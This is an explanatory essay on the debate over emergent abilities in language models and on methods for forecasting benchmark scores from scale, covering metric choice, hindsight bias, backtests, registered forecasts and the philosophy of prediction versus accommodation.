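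Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves continuously under a finer one. Wei defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in small models and present in large ones, so this ability would qualify if near-zero accuracy counts as absence. Schaeffer and colleagues require the change to be both sharp and unpredictable, and a steady curve under edit distance is evidence that it isn't sharp.

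### Whether the researchers chose edit distance in hindsight

Matthew Barnett shared the paper on the forum LessWrong in May 2023 and argued that predictable abilities would let people forecast dangerous ones. One commenter in the thread objected that anybody can find a smooth version of a curve in hindsight. The commenter found emergence interesting because it showed up under accuracy, a metric that people had chosen without thinking about scaling. Nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to produce jumps, while edit distance was brought in after the jumps were known, to explain them away.

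The reply was that partial credit is a natural idea. A researcher who had never heard of emergence might well want to reward a nearly right answer. If few did so, that may be because teachers rarely grade students this way, since partial credit takes more work to assign and teachers can't see the probabilities a student gives to each answer. On this view, accuracy still deserves a slight preference because it came first.

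Schaeffer and colleagues chose both metrics after the jumps were public, but the charge of hindsight applies less to the Brier score than to token edit distance. The Brier score dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, and BIG-Bench already included it. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted token edit distance from an older measure for comparing strings of characters. An established metric leaves the analyst less freedom than a custom-made one, though they still had dozens of established metrics to choose from.

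The same reply proposed settling the matter by keeping edit distance and the Brier score and checking whether later models also improve without jumps. If they do, the charge of fitting curves after the fact is much weaker. The critic asked in response what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since the paper, and the thread contains no example.

The proposed test is good because it fixes the metrics before the results are in, but it is fairly easy to pass. A prediction of "no jump" is compatible with a wide range of scores, so a family of models could improve steadily in edit distance even if every numerical forecast was wrong. And we still could not infer exact match from a correct forecast of edit distance. Another commenter put the practical standard more simply, saying that the aim is to know whether a given capability will appear in the model now in training.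 If we can learn that by extrapolating a smooth surrogate metric, the capability's emergence was a mirage.

### Tasks that stay abrupt under smooth metrics

The argument also fails for any task on which the continuous metric itself departs from its earlier trend. Wei gave an early example from BIG-Bench, a task in which a model converts text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on the correct answers has a large kink. Since the loss is continuous and falls with every small gain in their probability, a harsh scoring rule can't have caused the kink.

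He also plotted several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit and found that they rose sharply at the same point as the strict one. This is weaker evidence, because a metric that gives partial credit can still be steep. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this is true of BLEU, a common measure of overlap with a reference text. BLEU multiplies its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer therefore scores 0, because it contains no run of four words.

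In 2024 two groups found kinks in performance curves on MMLU, the 57-subject test on which Gopher's accuracy had seemed to jump. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved copies throughout training, and plotted their scores against training loss. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, both accuracy and the average probability of the right option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score fell earlier, but only while it was above 0.75, a range Du and colleagues discount.

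Du and colleagues also tested the models on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. Like MMLU, it is multiple choice, and the models answered it in a similar format. Accuracy on RACE improved steadily from the start, so the use of accuracy as the metric can't be the whole reason for the flat stretch on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder because its questions don't come with a text that contains the answers.

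*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about forecasting such take-off points from weaker models, but it also reports the same pattern. On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, emergence appeared both in accuracy and in a continuous metric based on log-probabilities.

Past the threshold, Du's curves bend upward gradually, so they are less sharp than the word "emergent" suggests. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* counts only a discontinuity in the continuous metric as evidence of a real break in the underlying ability, and a bend is not a discontinuity. The bend is still a problem for forecasters, because Wei's point about extending the flat part of a curve applies to the continuous metric too.

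Later studies have found abrupt changes in other ways. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how a model learned grammar during training, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. It used a continuous measure, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. For most grammatical rules, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did. Different rules improved at different times while the loss on general text fell smoothly throughout, which shows that a smooth average can be made up of uneven parts. However, the study followed one model over time, and Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish such changes from emergence across models of different sizes.

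Zhao and colleagues had found that models trained from different random seeds clustered into successful and failed runs, and they tested whether the metric explained this. An answer fails exact match if even one token is wrong, so they used the loss on the worst token in each answer as a continuous counterpart. By this measure, the runs on long addition still fell into two groups. They also reset the last layers of a small Qwen2.5 model in 80 different random ways and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies scored close to 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more. The loss on the answers also split into two groups.

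The same work offers an explanation for another pattern that Wei had cited against the metric account, in which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. An increasing transformation of the score cannot remove such a dip, because it keeps the models in the same order. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of size while the average among successful runs kept rising. The overall average fell because fewer runs succeeded at those sizes.

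## How a forecast differs from a fit, and tests that tell them apart

How much a smooth curve can reveal about the next model depends on what the analyst already knew when choosing the metric, the scale and the formula. The evidence comes in four grades:

| Grade | What the analyst does | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all points | Draws a curve through every score | Every score |
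| Held-out test | Fits a curve to some scores and checks it on the rest | Usually every score |
| Backtest | Applies one frozen rule at successive past dates, each time using only earlier scores | Every score, when choosing the rule |
| Registered forecast | Records the forecast and its method, then waits for the result | Nothing about the result |

A fit to all points easily looks good when there are few models. Suppose three models are equally spaced on the horizontal axis and their scores rise, with the middle score a fraction r of the way from the lowest to the highest. The best straight line through them has

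R² = 3 / (3 + (1 − 2r)²)

R² equals 1 if the middle score is exactly halfway between the other two. For three rising scores, its lowest possible value is 0.75, reached when the middle score equals one of the others. That value might still look respectable in a table.

A held-out test is harder to pass, but how much harder depends on which points the analyst leaves out. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares formulas for training loss in several ways. One test splits the runs at random into five groups and predicts each group from the other four. Every left-out run has fitted runs on both sides, so this test is close to interpolation. Developers mostly want to extrapolate, so the paper also holds out the runs with the most compute or the most data.

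Held-out tests of this harder kind have often gone well. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) predicted the error rates of larger image classifiers from smaller ones with an average deviation of 4.5%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a model to act over many steps. The prediction was close, but GPT-4 was already public when it was made.

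In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods on six benchmarks. They sorted 38 language models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the oldest three and predicted the newest. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure, either a model's Elo rating from users' head-to-head votes or PC-1, the weighted average of benchmark scores that best separates the models.

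| Typical error on frontier models | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the best method was typically wrong by about 8 percentage points. A frontier model here is one that scored at least as high as every earlier model, or every model with less compute. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because there were few frontier models.

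Both teams also made registered forecasts. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves and committed to checking them against future models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI had registered a forecast for GPT-4 before the model's training ended.

### Where hindsight gets in

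Knowledge of the answer can enter a fit, a held-out test or a backtest through five choices: the metric, the transformation, the tasks, the models to exclude and the range of models to fit. The invented curve from the discussion of rescaling illustrates how much freedom just two of these choices allow. Three models, each ten times the size of the one before, score 1.8, 13.5 and 36.8%, and the analyst extends a straight line to the next size up.

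| Scale | Line through all three scores | Line through the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 52% | 60% |
| log(−log s) | 61% | 61% |
| Probit | 72% | 67% |
| Logit | 79% | 68% |

If the next model scores anywhere between 52 and 79%, at least one of these eight forecasts will be within 4 percentage points of its score. An analyst who already knows the score can pick that forecast, describe the model as held out and report a small error. The score in the example is 61%, so even the untransformed line gives a small error if the analyst finds a reason to drop the smallest model.

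Researchers have even more freedom in choosing tasks. Someone who already knew which of Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks improve smoothly could run a held-out test on only those tasks and conclude that task scores are easy to predict.

Many exclusions have good reasons. Pimpale and colleagues needed models with Elo ratings, and Ruan and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of their main analysis because the extra training complicates comparisons. Such rules do no harm if researchers set them in advance, but someone who has already seen the scores can usually find a plausible reason to drop a model that fits poorly.

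A backtest holds the forecasting rule fixed, but the choice of rule can still reflect knowledge of later results. Pimpale and colleagues took their S-shaped curve from Ruan and colleagues, who had already tried it on about 100 public models. Pimpale and colleagues also compared six methods on the same data. If all six were equally good and their measured errors differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best would on average look about 1.3 standard deviations better than it was. In finance this problem is called backtest overfitting, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites work on estimating its probability. However, Pimpale and colleagues went on to use their second-best method, which predicts from release date through Elo, because nearly all public frontier models had Elo ratings.

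Researchers who can't avoid such a choice can at least disclose it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies economic forecasts by language models whose training data may have included the outcomes. The researchers saw how two ways of filling gaps in one comparison model's data performed on the test period, then chose a third. They disclose this and report all six versions, so readers can judge how much the choice mattered.

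### Why timing should matter at all

A line on the logit scale is the same distance from a score of 61% whether the analyst drew it before or after the test, so it is not obvious why the timing should matter. Philosophers of science have argued about this for almost two centuries, under the heading of prediction versus accommodation. In most recent work, a theory accommodates a result if someone built it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been built to do so.

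The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis, so a pure guess gains no support from being made first.

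An example by Patrick Maher suggests the opposite. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the advance predictor much more about the last toss, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than a method that works. Marc Lange replied with a coin that strictly alternates between tails and heads, where it hardly matters who made the predictions in advance because anyone can see the pattern. By the same reasoning, predicting in advance matters less for a scaling curve with dozens of closely spaced models and an obvious trend than for three scores and a free choice of scale.

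Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that whether data support a theory depends on whether they were used to build it, not on when they became known. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity. The drift still strongly supports the theory, because Einstein did not use it to construct general relativity. By contrast, a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can account for every fossil by adding that God also put the fossil patterns in the rocks. The amended theory fits the fossils perfectly, but the fit is no reason to believe in the creation.

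Worrall doesn't object to using data to set a theory's free parameter when the general theory has independent support. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist calculates it from a measured interference pattern. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength if one already has reason to accept the wave theory, but it is not evidence for the wave theory.

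This account applies well to rescaled curves. The general claim is that a skill improves smoothly with scale, and it leaves the transformation, slope and intercept open. The scores an analyst uses to choose these support a particular line only if there is independent reason to believe the general claim. If the analyst may choose any increasing function, any set of rising scores will fit, so the fit supports the general claim no more than the fossils support creationism. A score that the analyst did not use is real evidence, even if it was published years ago.

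The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that this makes evidence depend on who is using it. Two analysts might arrive at the same logit line, one after looking at the latest score and the other without seeing it. The score would then support the line for the second analyst but not for the first, although the line and the score are the same. Worrall answers that support depends on whether anyone needed the result to construct the theory, not on what a particular person did. That works in principle, but it is hard to apply to a transformation, because it is unclear whether anyone would have chosen log(−log s) without first seeing how the scores bend.

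Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that outsiders can usually tell whether a prediction came before the evidence, but have more trouble finding out whether a scientist used evidence that was already available. This is a good reason to care about timing even if Worrall is right. Others can check a registered date, and it guarantees that the forecaster did not use the result.

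Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, see accurate advance prediction as evidence against overfitting, the fitting of a curve to random noise in the data as well as to the underlying pattern. They imagine a scientist, Penny, who builds her theory from the first part of a dataset and predicts the rest accurately, and another, Annie, who builds hers from the whole dataset. An outsider who knows nothing else about the theories has reason to trust Penny's more, because a theory that had overfitted the early data would probably have missed the later data.

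This advantage disappears if the outsider can inspect both theories and calculate how well each balances fit against complexity. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike Information Criterion for this:

AIC score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so a formula with more of them has to fit better to get the same score. One might argue that counting parameters guards against overfitting and so makes forecasts unnecessary.

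For post-hoc rescaling, though, the number of fitted parameters, k, is misleading because it doesn't count the search for a scale. A line has a slope and an intercept, so k is 2 whether the scale is logit, log(−log s), or one that the analyst drew freehand to straighten these particular scores. Douglas and Magnus describe the same problem with polynomials. An analyst can turn a curve with many coefficients into a one-parameter model by writing fixed values for all but one into the formula, and no formal rule determines when that is legitimate. A forecast of a new score tests the whole procedure, including the choices that k leaves out.

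### Freezing the choices and scoring the forecast

For a fair test, a forecaster should write down every choice before the result exists. The proposal to keep using token edit distance and the Brier score on later models would settle the metric, but the record also needs the test questions, the prompts, the transformation, the models in the fit and the target model's training compute. It should also include the fitting code, because Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that incidental software settings can change a long-range forecast considerably while hardly changing the fit. The forecaster should also decide in advance what to do if the developer changes the plan, for example by training the model on twice the compute.

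Someone other than the developer should score a forecast, because a developer that has announced one has a motive to adjust the evaluation until the result agrees. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage here, because nobody could have manipulated existing data to fit a hypothesis that came later. Forecasters should also publish their failures, so that readers can judge whether a success was luck. Douglas and Magnus relate Eric Barnes's version of the coin example, in which a large community tries to predict the tosses and the one person who gets them right seems more lucky than expert.

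Once the result is in, the forecaster converts the forecast back into the original metric before measuring the error. In the invented example, the logit forecast's error of 0.89 is 18 percentage points, but the same error would be only about 3 points near the ceiling. Converting an average logit to a score also gives a different result from averaging the scores themselves. If the next model's logit is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average logit is 2, which converts to a score of 88%, but the two possible scores are 50% and 98%, which average 74%.

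The error means little until there is something to compare it with. Skill measures it against a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(baseline)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The usual baseline is a no-change forecast, in which the next score equals the last, and it can be hard to beat. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested fixed models on questions from successive years. For two versions of GPT-5.6, scores fell over time on one dataset and rose on the other. For every model and dataset, the most recent year's score was the best single-year predictor of the next year's.

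The no-change baseline predicts a scaling curve very well where it is flat and very badly where it jumps. If four models score 1, 2, 3 and 60%, its errors are 1, 1 and 57 percentage points, and the last accounts for over 99.9% of the total squared error. The skill of any other method then depends almost entirely on its forecast of the jump.

*Reading or Remembering?* found the same weakness in economic data. The swings of 2020 and 2021 affected the error more than all the other quarters combined, and one model's advantage changed sign depending on which of those years the researchers left out. They recommend reporting the result with each period left out in turn, along with the smallest advantage the test could have detected.

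The two rival forecasts are 61% and 79%. The no-change forecast is 37%, the last known score. The table shows each method's skill if the next model scores 61%, as in the example, and if it scores 80%.

| Forecast | Skill if the outcome is 61% | Skill if the outcome is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| log(−log s): 61% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Logit: 79% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Probit: 72% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Untransformed: 52% | 0.86 | 0.58 |
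| No change: 37% | 0 | 0 |

All four lines beat a forecast of no change in both cases, because scores rose and the lines slope upwards. Positive skill against this baseline is no reason to prefer one transformation over another, so the forecaster has to compare the transformations with each other. If the outcome is 61%, the logit forecast has four times the squared error of the untransformed line, so its skill relative to that line is −3. If the outcome is 80%, its relative skill is almost 1.

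The three known scores could not distinguish the two curves, because the curves nearly coincide over the fitted range and sampling error on a 200-question test could easily explain the logit line's misses of 0.3, 2.9 and 3.3 percentage points. Beyond that range the curves diverge. Their forecasts for the next score are 18 points apart, and its standard error is only about 3.5 points, so that one result can separate them.

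### Checking the stated intervals

A good forecast gives a range as well as a single number. If a forecaster gives 90% intervals, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. With ten independent forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer outcomes inside only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. One outcome is much weaker evidence, because an interval so narrow that it contains only half of all outcomes still has a 50% chance of containing the first. The forecaster should also report the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0 to 100% contains every outcome.

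Many intervals are too narrow because they allow for noise around a single fitted curve but ignore other curves that fit about as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much such curves differ for the standard formula for training loss, which is the sum of a floor, a power law in model size and a power law in the amount of data. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for parameter values that fit at least as well as those from the usual procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

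Part of that spread comes from software that stops before finding the best fit. But on a set of synthetic runs, two curves whose fitting errors were provably within 1% of the minimum still gave forecasts that differed by a factor of 75. To find the full spread, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the space of possible parameters into regions, discard any region that can't contain a good enough fit, and keep subdividing the rest. This gives a band that contains the forecast of every nearly optimal fit. The outcome can still fall outside the band if the formula is wrong.

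Other methods also depend on assumptions. *Practical Scaling Laws* puts 90% conformal bands around its forecasts for runs with the most compute. A conformal method sets the width of a band from the formula's errors on data outside the fit, so it works only if errors at the new scale resemble the earlier ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws a 90% band that widens with distance, but the band takes both the power law and the loss floor as given. Estimating the floor would add uncertainty, and a change in the data or training method could alter the curve itself.

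### Trying the search on curves with a break

An analyst who tries several transformations and reports the one that gives the straightest line should check how often the same search finds a straight line when it should not. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis is unlikely to pass it. One of her examples is a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to arise by chance, so finding a few did not severely test any hypothesis.

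To measure severity for a rescaling, the analyst simulates many curves that contain a sudden break, runs the same search on each, and counts how often it produces a straight line. A simple case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the first and third of three equally spaced models again score 1.8% and 36.8%, but the scores jump suddenly around the middle model, which is equally likely to score anything in between. Scores stop rising after the break, so a fourth model would also get 36.8%. The analyst counts a rescaled curve as straight if its R² is at least 0.98, the value for the logit line in the original example.

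Searching only the untransformed scale finds a straight line in 25% of these curves. Searching all five scales from the earlier example, including the plain logarithm, finds one in 52% of them. Every one of those lines mispredicts the fourth model by at least 16 percentage points. An R² of 0.98 after such a search is therefore almost no evidence against a break.

A real check should copy the number of models, their spacing and the number of test questions, since these affect how easily the search goes wrong. A long series of scores is much harder to straighten by accident than a series of three. The analyst should also run the search on simulated curves that are smooth, because a search that rejects every curve would pass the first check but be useless.

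### How far ahead, and from which side of the jump

Forecasting the performance of a model with twice the compute is easier than forecasting one with a thousand times the compute, so every result should be reported with its extrapolation distance. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that a least-squares forecast from a straight line is a weighted sum of the measurements. For three equally spaced models, the weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 when forecasting one step ahead, and −5/3, 1/3 and 7/3 when forecasting three steps ahead. If the last measurement is 3 units too high on the plotted scale, the forecast is therefore 4 units too high one step ahead and 7 units too high three steps ahead, even if the straight line is the right model.

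A curve that fits existing runs often doesn't forecast larger ones accurately. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted power laws to the losses of two training methods to find out which would be better at scale. One method's losses departed from its fitted curve before reaching ten times the compute of the fitted runs, and the other's did so before reaching thirty times. The fits predicted that one method would overtake the other at more than ten times the compute at which it actually did.

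Newer formulas have done better on runs that already exist. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of 112 runs from others that used less compute, with an average error of 0.60%. The standard formula's average error was 3.9 times as large, and it rose to 3.47% on runs with a nearly optimal balance of model size and data. A single average would have hidden this larger error on runs that especially interest developers.

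A formula that extrapolates correctly to one distance can fail at the next. Bode's Law, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt. Then astronomers found Neptune far from where the formula put it. Douglas and Magnus note that the formula had no explanatory theory behind it, which made it easy to dismiss the earlier successes as flukes.

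For emergent abilities, where the jump falls relative to the fitted models matters as much as how far the forecast extrapolates. In the invented example, the three fitted scores are already climbing, so a forecast of 61% tests the shape of a rise that is already visible. Forecasting the rise itself means fitting only models from before it, whose scores may contain almost no information. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* found that extrapolation generally worked unless the problem was ill-posed, which could happen when the fitted models were close to random guessing or when there were fewer measurements than free parameters. A forecaster should therefore report the highest score among the fitted models alongside the extrapolation distance. Two correct forecasts of 60%, one from models that score 37% and one from models that score 0%, may cover the same ratio of compute, but only the second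 tests whether the ability could have been predicted before it appeared.

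## From a smooth measure back to the score of interest

When small models score near chance, their scores show almost no trend to extend, but the probabilities they assign to the right answers may already be rising. In two-step forecasting, the forecaster first fits a curve from training compute to a surrogate measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and extends it to a larger model. The forecaster then converts the predicted surrogate into a predicted score, using a second curve fitted to models for which both measures are available.

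Wei had asked for a forecast of this kind in 2023. In the invented five-model example, exact match follows from loss because tokens are assumed to be right or wrong independently. Tokens in real answers are not independent, so researchers estimate the second curve from data.

### Llama 3's forecast for ARC Challenge

Meta described such a forecast in July 2024, when it released the Llama 3 language models. The largest has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

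For the first step, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and found the best model size at each compute budget. It then measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, normalised for answer length. Normalising by characters rather than tokens reduces the influence of the tokenizer. Meta fitted a straight line to this measure against the logarithm of compute and extended it to the 405-billion-parameter model. The extrapolation distance was 3,800.

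For the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve from the normalised log-likelihood to accuracy. The small models couldn't show how accuracy behaves in much stronger models, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to this fit. The largest has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second curve therefore had to extend only to a model with about 45 times that compute. But Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and a different mix of training data, so the forecast assumed that the same log-likelihood would correspond to the same accuracy in both families.

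Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and reports that it was only slightly too low. That is impressive given how far it extrapolates, and the method could have produced the number before training began. However, Meta published the forecast together with the result and illustrates the method with one of the many benchmarks on which it tested Llama 3, so for outsiders this is a held-out test on a benchmark that Meta selected.

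### How errors pass from one step to the next

The usual S-curve for the second step is

score(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss on the right answers, b is the chance level and a is the distance from chance to the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score has made half of its rise, and k sets the steepness. If the first step gets the loss wrong by a small amount δ, the score will be wrong by about a × k × s × (1 − s) × δ, where s is the fraction of the rise that the model has completed.

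Suppose chance is 25%, the ceiling is 100%, k is 10 and the predicted loss is off by 0.02. For a model that has completed 2% of the rise from chance to the ceiling, the error in the predicted score is 0.3 percentage points. For a model halfway up, it is 3.75 points, almost 13 times as much. A forecaster who checks the method on models near the floor will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

A bigger problem arises if every fitted model scores at the floor, because the data then do not determine L₀ or k. Forecasting the score directly from compute does not avoid this problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve of score against compute on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The fitted models had at most 10²⁰ FLOP and scored close to zero. A model with 1,000 times the largest fitted compute scored 25.9%, and the forecast was 13 percentage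 points too low.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how the two errors combine. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the 16 models took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The extrapolation distances were about 80 and 200.

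Their first step predicts the loss on the right answers from model size and the amount of training data, and their second uses the S-curve to predict the score from that loss. They fitted the S-curve to about 1,400 points per task, because each checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, has both a loss and a score. On four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

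They also measured each step's error separately. The table gives errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true value. The middle column shows the S-curve's error when they gave it the model's actual loss.

| Task | Loss (first step) | Score from the actual loss (second step) | Score from the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
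| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had used to show that the method works, the two errors added up. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the full forecast of accuracy was about 17% too low. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the errors mostly cancelled, so the full forecast was off by only 1.8% even though each step had a larger error. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that either curve is right, and forecasters should report the two errors separately.

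Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main eight tasks because the losses and scores were noisy. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model, and across ten tasks this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. A forecaster can calculate the fluctuation before the large model exists and use it to exclude tasks without knowing the result.

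The surrogate is harder to choose in advance. Replacing the loss on the right answers with the loss on general web text reduced the ARC Challenge error for the smaller target from 16.9% to 1.4%, but increased the MMLU error for the larger target from 0.7% to 5.0%. Choosing the better surrogate for each task after seeing these numbers would be another form of post-hoc rescaling. Bhagia and colleagues report all the combinations and recommend a task-specific loss in general. They compared the options on existing OLMo 2 models, so their results are a held-out test.

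Bhagia and colleagues' MMLU forecast is accurate for a format in which small models already make progress. They scored each question by checking which answer text the model gave the highest probability, without listing the options in the prompt. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Models can't do this well until they have several billion parameters, and Bhagia and colleagues found those scores harder to extrapolate from their small models.

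### Probability on the wrong answers

The second step can fail even if the first is perfect, because accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to trace how information about scale is lost when log-probabilities are converted to accuracy.

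The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. The next step keeps only the listed options and divides by their total, so that their probabilities add up to 1. Accuracy and the Brier score both come from these normalised probabilities. In this invented example, a larger model improves by the first measure and gets worse by all the others:

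| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two options | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Right answer's share among the four options | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has learned what kind of text belongs in the answer, which raises the probability of both the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Someone who correctly predicted that the right answer's probability would rise from 0.02 to 0.04 would still not know whether the model gets the question right. Even knowing the right option's share of the total probability across the four options may not be enough. If that share is 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three options split the remainder evenly, but not when one of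 them has the full 0.6.

To measure how common this is, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between compute and score for each question across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. After normalising over the answer options, only 40% did. Switching from the normalised probability to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

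The Brier result matters for the dispute over emergence because in their 2023 "mirage" paper, Schaeffer and other researchers made LaMDA's jumps disappear by rescoring its answers with the Brier score. The 2024 results show that this can remove a jump without making the score more predictable. The Brier score changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so all the uncertainty about them remains.

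Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes nothing if both are much less probable than the right answer, but it can change the result if one of them is close. The average probability on wrong options is also a poor guide to the probability of the strongest wrong option on any particular question.

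This explains why errors may not cancel, but it doesn't show that benchmark averages are unpredictable. The correlations describe individual questions in existing models and don't test any forecast. Correlations for accuracy can also be misleading, because a question that every model answers correctly has no correlation with compute but is very easy to predict. Bhagia and colleagues also forecast average accuracy on MMLU closely. Their S-curve works as long as the probabilities on wrong options keep changing with the loss as they did in the small models.

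The direct remedy would be to forecast the probability of every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together, which is encouraging, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, using a surrogate loss that takes the wrong answers into account. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the forecast error on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, from 9.4% to 5.4%. But it raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%, so a surrogate closer to the score of interest can still give worse forecasts.

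### Averages that cannot be inverted

The conversion can also fail because of averaging. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used the mean log pass rate on coding problems, where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. Consider two models on two problems:

| | First problem | Second problem | Mean log pass rate | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.5 |
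| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.3 |

A model with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems has the same mean log pass rate, about −1.20, as a model with a pass rate of 0.3 on both, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.3. Their mean pass rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so no formula can recover the mean pass rate from the mean log alone, even if the mean log is forecast perfectly.

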